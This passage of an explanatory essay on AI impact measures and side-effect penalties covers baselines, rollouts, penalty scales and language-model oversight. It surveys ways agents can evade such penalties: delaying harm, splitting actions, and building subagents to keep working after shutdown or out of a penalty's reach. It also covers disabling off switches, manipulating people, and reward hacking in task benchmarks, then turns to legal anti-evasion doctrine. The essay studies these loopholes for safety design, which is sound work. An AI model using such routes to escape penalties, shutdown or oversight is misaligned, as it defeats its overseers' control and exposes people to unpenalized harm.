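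Some of the 2026 experiments used longer tasks. Dynalize also worked in counseling conversations with up to four replies, where the habits it found and penalized overlapped with the earlier ones. Ward and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on recorded programming sessions and tested it on 99 tasks of up to 64 turns. When instructed to cheat, the GRAFT version never did, while the untrained model cheated on about 30% of tasks. But that was a single training run, and it involved no penalty. TerminalBench comes closest to the plant's problem because it combines many steps with a penalty, but checking one command at a time is a poor way to find slow harm. A rule against deleting a database would catch the deletion but might miss a change to a setting that makes the database fail a week later.

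None of these experiments penalizes a fast route and then looks for a slower one with the same result. There is some reason to expect that training would first find another fast route that escapes the penalty. The undetected cheat in Countdown already appeared in 1.6% of attempts, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce. If a longer route took five choices and the model made each one 20% of the time, it would complete the route about once in 3,125 attempts. But this assumes the choices are independent. A model that plans ahead could choose the whole route at once, and training might then find it much sooner.

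## Penalizing change from a baseline instead of listed events

Designers who can't list every slow harm can instead use an impact measure, which penalizes an agent for how much it changes the world, whatever the change is. In principle, this covers a death from solvent exposure that isn't recorded on any register.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's score at each step as

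task reward − β × d(s; b),

where s is the actual state of the world, b is the baseline, the state used for comparison, and d measures the deviation between them. The number β sets how much deviation matters. A robot crossing a room can walk around a vase at the cost of a little time, so a moderate β is enough to save the vase. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty. Nobody has to tell either robot that vases matter more than eggs.

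### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi toward a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it pushes the sushi off the belt. Eaten sushi counts as a deviation from the starting state, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the person's food away, a problem called interference.

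The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. In that state, the person would have eaten the sushi, so the agent has no reason to interfere. The idea goes back to *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, in which Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) compared the world with one where nobody had managed to turn the AI on. They suggested checking millions or billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, hoping that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them.

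This baseline creates a different problem called offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own effects to return to the baseline. In a second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent loses points at every remaining step of the episode while the vase is intact. After collecting its reward, the agent can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt to break.

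The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive. It is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did up to its last step and then done nothing. The agent is therefore penalized for each change only once, when it makes it. Once the vase is off the belt, it would stay intact even if the agent did nothing, so an intact vase brings no further penalty.

### Measuring the deviation

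Krakovna and colleagues build their measure from reachability. If an agent needs n steps to get from state x to state y, and nothing happens by chance, then

R(x; y) = γᵣⁿ,

where γᵣ is a discount factor. If the agent can never get there, R is 0. With γᵣ = 1, R is 1 for every state the agent can reach, however long it takes.

A simple penalty would be 1 − R(s; b), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. But this "unreachability" takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead covers every state x that the agent might want to reach:

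d(s; b) = average over all x of max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0).

It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Attainable utility replaces the states with a set of goals. If V_g(s) is the most that the agent could achieve on goal g from state s, then

d(s; b) = average over all g of |V_g(b) − V_g(s)|.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes both gains and losses in an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. These goals are used only to measure impact. They were chosen at random, and as few as five were enough in a test with a movable crate. Turner and his coauthors argue that most goals depend on similar things, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

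Relative reachability penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but each additional vase adds less to the penalty. Suppose a room holds many vases and nobody can mend a broken one. With γᵣ = 1, breaking the first vase puts half of all combinations of broken and intact vases out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2. The second adds 1/4, and the tenth adds less than 1/1,000. An agent that has broken a few vases therefore has little reason to spare the rest, which is a serious weakness if the harm is many people's deaths. Attainable utility with one goal per vase would penalize each broken vase equally.

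Attainable utility has a different weakness. It measures what the agent itself can achieve, and the death of a worker who left the plant ten years ago may hardly affect that. For the penalty to reflect such a death, someone would have to include goals that depend on former workers being alive.

### The gridworld results

Krakovna and colleagues tested these choices in the sushi and vase worlds and in a third world, where a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't get it out again, while a slightly longer path leaves the box where the agent can still move it. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs.

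| Deviation measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Traps the box | Traps the box; also puts the vase back if γᵣ is below 1 | Traps the box |
| Relative reachability | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back, unless γᵣ = 1 and only losses count | Passes all three |
| Attainable utility | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back, though only some of the time if only losses count | Passes all three |

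Relative reachability with γᵣ = 1 passes the vase test with the inaction baseline because taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurs no penalty for the agent to offset. With the unreachability penalty, the agent avoids taking the sushi only by accident. It can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and doesn't affect its choices.

For each combination, the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that produced the best behavior, judged by a score hidden from the agent. The table therefore shows whether some β works, but it provides little evidence about whether designers could find that value without already being able to recognize every side effect.

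In a fourth world, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached the goal. With the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses of reachability or attainable utility disabled the switch, because staying on preserved their options. Agents penalized for changes in either direction did not disable it. This is a good reason to penalize gains as well as losses, although doing so also discourages useful improvements.

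### The delay gap

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed harm. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will break two steps later. Just after the move, the vase is intact in both the actual state and the baseline. From the next step on, the baseline starts with the vase already on the belt, so the vase would break even if the agent did nothing. When it breaks, the actual state matches the baseline, and the agent receives no penalty.

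Measures based on future options don't close this gap by themselves, because they assume that the agent could still act later. Turner and colleagues show this with an example in which the agent is shut down unless it disables an off switch within two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal gives one point for each step it remains on. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. The difference between staying on forever and shutting down is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points at the discount factor γ of 0.996 they used.

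The usual repair is to compare two inaction rollouts, forecasts in which the agent does nothing further, one from the actual state and one from the baseline. The vase breaks in the first forecast and survives in the second, so the agent pays when it puts the vase on the belt. In their version, Krakovna and colleagues replace each value V(s) with

(1 − γ) × [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …],

where s₀ is the current state and s₁, s₂ and so on are the predicted states after it.

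In Turner and colleagues' experiments, AUP with nine-step rollouts passed all five gridworld tests, including the off-switch test. A version without rollouts failed only the off-switch test.

Discounting weakens this repair. A lasting loss of size D that begins k steps ahead changes the weighted sum by

(1 − γ) × (γᵏ + γᵏ⁺¹ + …) × D = γᵏD.

At γ = 0.95, a loss that begins 60 steps ahead has a weight of about 0.05. β would have to be more than twenty times larger to deter it as strongly as an immediate loss of the same size. The agent receives the penalty when it acts, but the penalty is still small if the route is slow enough.

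Designers could use a higher γ for the rollout than for the task. At γ = 0.999, the same late loss has a weight of 0.94. But temporary harm then counts for less. A loss that starts now and lasts ten steps has a weight of 1 − γ¹⁰, which falls from 0.40 at γ = 0.95 to 0.01 at γ = 0.999. The designers would also need a model that predicts much further ahead, whereas Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect one. Comparing the two rollouts at a single future step, as Turner and colleagues did, avoids the discounted sum but misses any effect that begins after that step.

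### The red light and the open door

Rollouts can fail even with perfect predictions and no discounting. Krakovna gives the example of a car that earns a reward for reaching the end of a straight road. Once it has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed unless it takes another action. The road ahead has a red light and a pedestrian crossing.

When the car accelerates, the rollout predicts that it will hit the pedestrian, and the car incurs a penalty that stopping won't remove. From then on, the baseline is that the car runs the light, so hitting the pedestrian adds no further penalty. Braking would be a change from that baseline and might itself incur a penalty. The original inaction baseline would compare the car with one that never moved, which would give it a reason to brake.

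The door example has the same structure. An agent must open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, wind may knock things over or burglars may get in. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Krakovna explained that the stepwise baseline penalizes even closing the door, because an open door has become the default. Suppose opening the door changes the predicted future enough to incur a 10-point penalty, and closing it reverses that change. If gains and losses both count, an agent that closes the door is penalized 20 points, while one that leaves it open is penalized 10. If only losses count, closing the door adds no penalty but doesn't cancel the first one, so the agent has no reason to spend time on it.

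The trouble comes partly from assuming that the agent will do nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues point out that this assumption lets an agent jump but not plan its landing. They suggest rollouts that follow the agent's actual policy. An agent driving a car would then receive no penalty for accelerating if it planned to brake. But if it could revise its plan, it could decide at the light not to brake, and a stepwise comparison with doing nothing would still not penalize it.

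Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash at the next bend. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. When the default is a disaster, an agent could therefore cause any smaller harm the disaster would have included without being penalized.

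### Changing the task reward

Krakovna came to favor something closer to the original inaction baseline. Penalizing delayed effects properly requires giving the agent a reason to undo them, and the stepwise baseline gives it none. But the inaction baseline also gives the agent a reason to undo the task itself, as it did with the vase. An agent should close the door after going out but leave the rescued vase alone, and neither baseline distinguishes the two cases.

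Her main proposal is to use the task reward to make the distinction. The vase agent earned its 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, so it lost nothing by putting the vase back. In an early version of the world, it repeatedly moved the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward again, until Krakovna changed the layout to prevent this. If the agent earned points at every step the vase was safe, it would lose those points by putting the vase back. This works only if the reward per step is larger than the penalty per step, βd.

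When such a reward isn't feasible and rewards are rare, Krakovna suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns one. Once the agent earned a reward for taking the vase off the belt, the new baseline would include the intact vase. An agent that opened the door on its way to the store would still have a reason to close it, because it would not yet have earned a reward. The designers would still need rollouts at each restart and at the end of the episode to count harm already under way at those points.

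Lindner and colleagues have three objections to rewarding an agent for every step it spends in a state where the task is done. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of those states. Many tasks have no clear point of completion. An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing also has a reason to avoid being shut down.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, also pointed out that a cure for cancer lets people live longer and do things they otherwise wouldn't have done. All of that deviates from the inaction baseline, so designers would have to reward each good consequence to stop the agent from undoing it. Krakovna agreed that this was hard and had no good answer.

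Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a whole plan for a fixed period and compares its result with doing nothing over the same period. The agent could then close the door it had opened, but it would have no reason to reverse changes from years ago that other people had come to rely on. It would also face no penalty for harm that occurred after the period ended, just as a hospital judged on deaths within thirty days faces none for later deaths.

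### Splitting an action into smaller steps

The plant's spill rule failed because each release of 9.1 kilograms counted as zero. A penalty that sums absolute changes counts even small ones. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a 2018 post that introduced AUP, Turner argues that an agent can't reduce its penalty by dividing a plan into smaller steps.

Take one auxiliary goal, and let vᵢ be how well the agent could pursue it after carrying out the first i steps of its plan and then waiting until the plan's end. Step i costs |vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁|. By the triangle inequality,

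|v₁ − v₀| + |v₂ − v₁| + … + |vₙ − vₙ₋₁| ≥ |vₙ − v₀|.

The right-hand side is the penalty for making the whole change in one action. If v falls from 10 to 4, the penalty is 6 whether it falls at once or in three equal steps. If v first rises to 12 and then falls to 4, the total penalty is 2 + 8 = 10. Splitting a change into smaller steps therefore never lowers the total penalty, and it raises the total when v changes direction along the way.

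The argument holds only if the measure registers every change, however small. If the measure rounds changes below 1 down to zero, an optimizer can go from 10 to 4 in seven equal steps without penalty, and the spill problem returns.

It also requires a divisor that doesn't grow as the agent acts. Turner's post divides each penalty by the impact of a tiny reference action, such as making one paperclip, and always uses the smallest value calculated so far. The gridworld experiments in *Conservative Agency* divide by the agent's current ability to achieve all its auxiliary goals. With that divisor, an agent that raises its ability from 10 to 100 in one step receives a penalty of 90/10 = 9. If it takes tiny steps instead, each increase is divided by a slightly larger total, and the sum approaches ln 10, or about 2.3. The penalty for gaining power gradually would be roughly a quarter of the penalty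 for gaining it all at once.

Discounting can also reduce the total penalty for splitting a change into small steps. If the agent discounts later penalties at γ = 0.99, a hundred equal steps incur about 63% of the penalty for one immediate change of the same total size. This helps the agent only if most of its benefit isn't delayed as much as the penalties.

Turner's agent plans within a fixed period, and the post lists delaying an impact until after that period as a known way to game the penalty. As the end approaches, the penalty covers less of the future. In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without running over a dog. It avoided the dog, but it fitted its timing to the scoring period by waiting until near the end of its plan to enter the dog's path. It waited because each partial plan was scored as if the agent then stood still, and standing in the path would have had an impact.

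The sum also covers only one agent's actions, so the argument doesn't apply if the agent can delegate some steps to a machine or person whose actions aren't counted. Armstrong and Levinstein raise the related risk that many AIs, each with a low impact, could together have a large one.

Turner proposed blocking such tricks by penalizing any step that doesn't make the agent's main goal more achievable than doing nothing would. The post offers this as speculation, without an experiment. The penalty would discourage pointless delays, but it would also discourage an agent going to the store from closing the front door, since that doesn't help it get there.

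Even when the argument holds, this approach also penalizes legitimate work. Changes never cancel, so a robot receives a larger penalty for making many small corrections than for doing the same job in one smooth movement. Some people suggested to Turner that the penalty shouldn't depend on how finely an agent divides its actions. Scoring the whole plan at once would come closer to that, but the agent's preferences might then change partway through the plan.

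### Choosing the penalty scale

An impact penalty also applies to useful work, so a large enough penalty weight β stops the agent from doing anything, whereas even a far too large event penalty still allows work that causes no counted events. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, finishing an episode left the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal, so reaching the goal earned 1 − β, and the agent never finished when β was above 1.

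One could start with a large β and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues thought this would reduce the risk of deploying an agent that wasn't conservative enough. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that the agent could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Lindner and colleagues add that if β falls in fixed steps, a step may skip the safe range. Delay can also remove the safe range altogether.

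In the earlier chemical plant example, running hot was worth 100, slow exposure 90 and running safely 40. Shutting down, a new option, is worth 0. Suppose running hot has an impact of 1, running safely 0.3, shutting down 0, and slow exposure 0.9, of which 0.3 comes from ordinary operation and 0.6 from later deaths.

| Penalty scale β | Choice if later deaths have full weight | Choice if they have weight 0.05 |
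|---|---|---|
| Below 15 | Running hot | Running hot |
| 15 to 86 | Running hot | Slow exposure |
| 86 to 133 | Running safely | Slow exposure |
| 133 to 273 | Shutting down | Slow exposure |
| Above 273 | Shutting down | Shutting down |

With full weight, owners who lower β gradually will reach a range in which the controller runs the plant safely. With a weight of 0.05, the impact of slow exposure is only 0.33, so the controller goes directly from shutting down to exposing workers, however gradually the owners lower β.

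Choosing a better β also can't make up for measuring the wrong kind of change. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant penalized for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless oxygen. A high β shuts the plant down, and a lower one permits the toxic reaction. Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about what people value. Needing this information brings back part of the problem of listing harms, though people may be able to provide it as rough weights on different outcomes.

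### Larger environments and language models

The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is impractical beyond small grids. AUP scales better because an agent can learn how well it could pursue a few goals without listing every state. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP in SafeLife, a set of large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and avoided many side effects, with a modest drop in performance.

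Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty for language-model agents. Several weaker models score each action the agent might take, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between their scores for that action and their scores for a cautious baseline action. The method doesn't require anyone to choose β in advance. After each step, it sets

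new β = β + η × (loss − α),

where α is the rate of violations the designers will tolerate, η is a step size, and the loss is 0 if the action did no avoidable harm and up to 1 if it did. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a full violation raises β by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005, so one violation in twenty steps keeps it level.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games with labels for harms such as deception and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options. The baseline was whichever action had the fewest violations. In one game, over ten runs of 100 steps each:

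| Target violation rate | Actual rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 |
| 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the 15% target, the agent committed far fewer violations than with no penalty and earned about the same reward. Overman and Bayati also prove that the average loss eventually falls to α or below, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces. The proof assumes every action other than the baseline has a penalty above zero. If the scoring models give a harmful action the same scores as the cautious one, no value of β will make the agent avoid it.

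The method also brings back a counting rule, because β responds only to recorded losses. Overman and Bayati allow for losses recorded up to D steps late, which adds at most D/(t + 1) to their bound on the average after step t. With a delay of 60 steps, this adds up to 0.6 by the end of a 100-step game, so the guarantee is of little use until the agent has acted for thousands of steps. Harm that nobody ever records is worse, because each step that causes it counts as harmless, which lowers β and makes the agent less cautious.

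## Harm done through other people and other machines

The impact measures described so far score an agent on its own actions. But an agent can also get people to act for it, or build a machine that does. Designers then have to decide how much of what those people and machines do should count against the agent.

### Turner's dilemma

Turner wrote about this choice in 2018, shortly before proposing AUP. An agent can cause a forest fire by lighting it, by persuading someone else to light it, or by starting a long chain of events that ends with someone lighting it. For an agent that can predict everything, these cases are more alike than they seem, because in each one the fire happens if the agent acts and doesn't happen if it refrains.

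An agent penalized for what people do in response to it has a reason to restrain them, which Turner calls clinginess. At the chemical plant, a controller that lost points for contractors' accidents might lock contractors out when the ventilation needed repair. Leaving people's responses out of the penalty gives the agent a reason to act through them, which Turner calls scapegoating. The controller might then offer contractors a bonus for working dangerously fast.

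Turner tried several comparisons meant to isolate the agent's own effects, assuming that the agent predicts perfectly and knows who the other agents are. The simplest compares the agent's plan with doing nothing, as the inaction baseline does. This works when the agent makes a single choice and nobody has time to react, but once people can react, the difference also includes their responses to the plan.

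Turner's next version holds people's behavior fixed:

penalized effects = effects(h, m) − effects(h, ∅),

where m is the agent's plan, ∅ is doing nothing, and h is what people do after seeing m. Their reactions appear on both sides, so they should cancel. But suppose the agent pushes a vase to where someone can break it, and that person decides to do so. In the comparison the person makes the same movement, but the vase isn't there, so it survives. The agent is therefore charged for the other person's decision.

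Comparing one step at a time avoids this. For each step, the penalty compares the plan through that step with the plan through the step before. Breaking the vase isn't one of the agent's steps, so the agent isn't penalized for it. However, an agent that pushes a vase off a table and catches it is now penalized for a breakage that never happens, because the vase would have broken if the agent had stopped after the push. Turner fixed this by penalizing an effect only if it also occurs at the same time in the real outcome.

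This final version handles all the vase examples, but the agent can still threaten someone into breaking a vase. Turner knew of no value-neutral way to distinguish a person who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who decides to break it after seeing the agent do something. Turner suspected the trade-off was fundamental, but thought a solution might resemble the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the people who produced it.

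Krakovna replied that the final version gave the agent an incentive to manipulate people, but she was less sure about clinginess, because stopping people from doing anything is a large effect. A penalty that included people's responses might just make the agent careful about influencing them. Turner didn't see how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to offset. Krakovna suggested that the trade-off might instead be between manipulation and offsetting. Comparing with doing nothing from the start discourages manipulation but encourages offsetting, and a stepwise comparison does the reverse.

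She later noticed that an agent could channel its impact not only through people but also through physical processes too complicated for anyone to model. Turner answered that the simulations were meant to run indefinitely and would catch delayed effects, but agreed that this demanded a lot from a model.

Turner wrote in the post introducing AUP that the measure escaped the dilemma because it tracks what the agent is able to do and doesn't assign blame. On this view, an agent that builds a powerful successor should incur about the same penalty as one that becomes that powerful itself, but Armstrong showed that this isn't always true.

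### An idle agent with a busy subagent

A subagent is a separate system that an agent builds or directs to pursue its goal. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) argues that a subagent can defeat any impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing on its last step. If the agent did nothing on that step, the baseline and the actual state are the same, so the deviation is zero however designers measure it. An agent can therefore build a subagent and then do nothing while the subagent pursues the goal, and it can be penalized only for building the subagent.

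Armstrong's *Appendix* (2020) describes a case where even the construction incurs no penalty. A robot earns a reward when a robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the way contain devices that permanently give a robot the power to teleport. The designers use AUP with one auxiliary goal, pressing a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. The robot starts two moves from a device, and a large enough penalty makes it stay exactly two moves from one along the whole corridor. It zigzags to the blue button without gaining any power, as the designers intended.

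Suppose there are parts for a second robot nearby. The first robot stays two moves from a device while it builds, so its own ability to reach the red button never changes and it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing while the second robot goes to a device and teleports to the blue button. This plan is better than walking if walking would take at least three turns longer than building. When a commenter asked why the first robot should earn anything for this, Armstrong replied that if the first robot had to be at the button, the second could carry it there.

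Turner welcomed the example and called the problem the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement.

### The penalty for building the subagent

Krakovna saw this as another case of delayed effects, which inaction rollouts are supposed to catch. A rollout from the moment the agent finishes the subagent should include what the subagent will do. Armstrong's robot avoided the penalty because its auxiliary goal counted only its own presses of the red button and the subagent never went to the button. Designers could choose goals that a subagent is bound to affect, such as a reward for reaching any state other than the starting state. If the agent idles, its world stays the same without a subagent but changes with one, so building the subagent incurs a penalty.

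Armstrong accepted that rollouts restrict the subagent, but argued that they restrict it less than the first robot is restricted when acting alone. The first robot would be penalized for pressing the red button or for gaining the power to teleport. The subagent can't press the button either, but it can gain the power. The original limit on what the agent could do therefore becomes a limit only on what the subagent does.

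The penalty for building the subagent also has to be larger than the penalty for doing the job directly. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, with a penalty of 1 point per step, for a total of 100. Building a subagent takes 5 steps at 1 point each, and the rollout adds 30 points for what the subagent will do. The agent's total penalty is then 35 points, with nothing added afterward, so it builds the subagent even though the rollout worked.

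Krakovna agreed that this comparison matters and gave a reason an agent can incur large penalties for doing the work itself. On the winding road, for example, it may be penalized at every bend for steering away from the predicted crash. If it hands the wheel to a subagent, it avoids those repeated penalties. She considered this a general fault in rollouts that designers need to fix anyway.

### Three measures with a fixed baseline

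Unlike the stepwise baseline, the original inaction baseline doesn't change when the agent becomes idle. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong compared how well three measures work under each baseline. "Twenty billion questions" is Armstrong's name for the earlier proposal to check a huge list of facts about the world.

| Measure | Can the agent build a subagent without penalty? | Does the subagent defeat the penalty under the stepwise baseline, without rollouts? | Does it do so under the inaction baseline? |
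|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Yes | Mostly |

The "twenty billion questions" penalty still works with subagents under the inaction baseline because it doesn't refer to the agent. If the air pressure in Dhaka changes, the penalty is the same whether the agent or its subagent changed it. Attainable utility measures what one particular agent can achieve, so a subagent can become powerful without changing it.

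Armstrong illustrates this with another grid. A robot can reach the blue button in 28 moves through a long corridor, or in 9 through a short one that passes the red button. It starts eight moves from the red button, and getting closer counts as a gain in power. If the penalty for gaining power is large, the robot takes the long corridor. At a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 is worth 0.95²⁸, or about 0.24, by that route. If the robot instead spends five turns building a subagent that takes the short corridor, the reward arrives after 14 turns and is worth about 0.49. The subagent passes beside the red button, but the penalty depends on the builder, which is still eight moves away.

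For this to work, the builder has to give up control of the subagent. If it could order the subagent onto the red button, its own power would rise as the subagent approached the button. The subagent also can't step on the red button on its way, because the builder could then achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting.

Penalties for losing power are harder to evade. A builder that has to give its own legs to the subagent can no longer walk to the red button, and it is penalized for that loss unless the subagent still obeys it. This is why relative reachability, which penalizes only losses, does better in the table. Unfortunately, in Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test, it was the penalty on gains that stopped agents from disabling the switch, and a subagent weakens that part of the penalty.

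Any penalty based on what an agent could do later gives it a reason to restrict its own future actions, even when it has no subagent. For example, if the robot could prevent itself from turning while it walked, it could go straight past the red button without ever being able to press it.

In 2020, Turner proposed measuring power by the agent's ability to achieve its main goal, since an agent has little reason to build a subagent that keeps this ability low. Armstrong replied that the penalty would still be zero whenever the agent did nothing, and that an agent could time the construction so that pausing never looked worse than continuing. Turner largely agreed that self-imposed restrictions were the underlying problem, but expected better designs to solve it. Armstrong worked out these examples by hand, so they show that the loophole exists but don't show that a trained agent would find it.

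### The off switch

Armstrong's *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015) applies the same reasoning to shutdown. Installing an off switch is easy, and Armstrong thought designers could motivate an AI to let people use it. But if the AI has created subagents to carry on its task, switching off the original achieves little. Even an AI that wants to shut down has no particular reason to want its subagents to shut down too.

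Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each hour its task continues, up to 100 hours, and people plan to switch it off after 10. The designers deduct λ points if it disables the switch. Building a subagent that continues the task reduces its score by 5 points.

| Plan | Score if only disabling the switch counts | Score if continuing after shutdown also counts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | 10 | 10 |
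| Disable the switch | 100 − λ | 100 − λ |
| Leave the task to a subagent | 95 | 95 − λ |

Under the narrow rule, any penalty above 5, however large, makes the subagent the best plan. The switch works, but the task people wanted to stop continues. Under the broader rule, a penalty above 90 makes accepting shutdown the best plan. But Turner's dilemma returns if the rule counts any continuation, whoever is responsible, because it then also counts engineers who take over the job by hand, and the agent has a reason to hinder them.

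The designers could also stop awarding points once someone uses the switch. The subagent's later work would then earn the agent nothing, and building it would only lose the agent 5 points. The agent would still have a reason to keep people from using the switch, perhaps by persuading them that it was unnecessary.

An impact measure with rollouts offers some protection because it forecasts what happens after the agent stops. That forecast should include a subagent's later work, since an agent that has been switched off affects the world much as an idle one does. Turner made a similar argument for AUP, but left open whether it mattered that an agent's existing operations may continue after it stops.

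An AI will also probably create fewer uncontrollable subagents because the easiest subagent to make is a copy of itself, and a copy of a system that accepts shutdown should accept it too. To make one that resists, the AI would probably have to retrain it, which people could notice more easily than copying, and it would have trouble getting the new system to do what it wanted. This is reassuring only if the original's disposition to accept shutdown applies to whichever system is running. In Armstrong's examples, the subagent has the same goal and penalty as the original, but the penalty still refers to the original. Similarly, a copy might want to protect the original's off switch but not care about its own.

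### Defining a subagent

In ordinary software, a subagent is easy to recognize. *Changes to Subagents* (Willison, 2026), part of a guide to programming with AI agents, describes tools in which a parent agent pauses while a subagent runs. The subagent starts with a fresh context, so its work doesn't use up the parent's limited supply of tokens, the units of text a model processes. This is a legitimate way to divide a job, but a penalty on only the parent's actions would miss any harm the subagent does during the pause. Designers can fix that by applying the same penalties to every subagent the tool launches.

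That definition fails once an agent can act outside the tool. In 2015, Armstrong asked whether a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code that occasionally communicate from different computers would count as a subagent. An idea that spreads through a population could make everyone a subagent. Armstrong's best definition at the time was a reactive intelligence that can plan, but an agent could get around it by building something that didn't react in the specified way. In the corridor example, the subagent could be as simple as a boulder rolling in the right direction. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could have achieved by choosing another path, so designers can't simply add the subagent's abilities to the builder's.

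Armstrong tried another definition in *Tackling the subagent problem* (2016), based on how much information a system processes. Suppose an AI wants a paperclip that lies behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the rest. The AI will be asleep when someone announces the right door, but it can program a robot to act for it. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens to the announcement always succeeds. The difference between these success rates measures the robot's agency.

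Armstrong then added a guard. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, while an unarmed one has to persuade or trick the guard, which takes much more information processing. The most violent robot would therefore seem the least like an agent. Armstrong thought the definition would probably fail without another idea.

Krakovna answered that an impact measure doesn't need a definition of a subagent. With the goal she suggested, the measure only has to recognize the starting state, and the penalty covers anything that changes that state, whether a subagent or a boulder. Armstrong had similarly noted in 2015 that most methods for reducing impact limit the influence of subagents without trying to ban them. But he worried that subagents could exploit any gap in the definition of influence.

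A commenter on Armstrong's illustrated post thought that designers would eventually have to deal with responsibility. If Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, responsibility depends on Carl's age and many other factors, and people have developed complicated rules for such cases. The commenter expected impact measures for complex environments to need similar detail. Turner disagreed, calling responsibility a red herring and noting that simple measures had already worked in larger environments. However, those tests didn't include an agent that could build a capable subagent. In the shutdown example, a rule that ignores responsibility treats a subagent the same as the engineers who take over the task.

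## How law treats indirect routes, and why it cannot close them all

Lawmakers and judges have dealt with indirect routes for much longer than designers of impact measures have. People who know exactly what a tax or criminal law covers can arrange their affairs to stay just outside it. Anti-evasion rules target such arrangements. Some let a court ignore the indirect route, some punish the attempt to avoid another rule, and some undo what a person did beforehand.

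### A company that lasted six days

In 1928 a taxpayer named Gregory owned all the stock of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares of Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had transferred them directly to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. But the law did not tax stock that a shareholder received in a corporate reorganization, which it defined to include a transfer of assets to another company under the same owner's control.

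On September 18 she set up a company, Averill. Three days later, United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, which issued all its own shares to her. On September 24 Averill dissolved and gave her the Monitor shares, which she sold for $133,333.33. She reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, the price minus her cost. The tax authorities treated the whole price as a dividend, so she owed much more tax.

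The Supreme Court ruled against her in *Gregory v. Helvering* in 1935. Justice Sutherland accepted that the plan followed the terms of the definition, and that people may lawfully arrange their affairs to pay less tax. The Court based its decision on whether she had done what Congress meant by a reorganization, which was to rearrange a business, and not on her motive. She had not done this, because Averill had no business and was never meant to have one.

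The court in effect replaced a counting rule based on formal features with one based on their purpose. Paperwork alone can't satisfy such a rule, but it also gives people less warning of what they will owe. Sancilio (2013), in *Clarifying (or Is It Codifying?) the “Notably Abstruse”*, points out that American judges have also long held the opposite principle. In 1930 Justice Holmes wrote that the point of drawing a line in the law is that people may deliberately go as close to it as they like.

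### Three tests for merging steps

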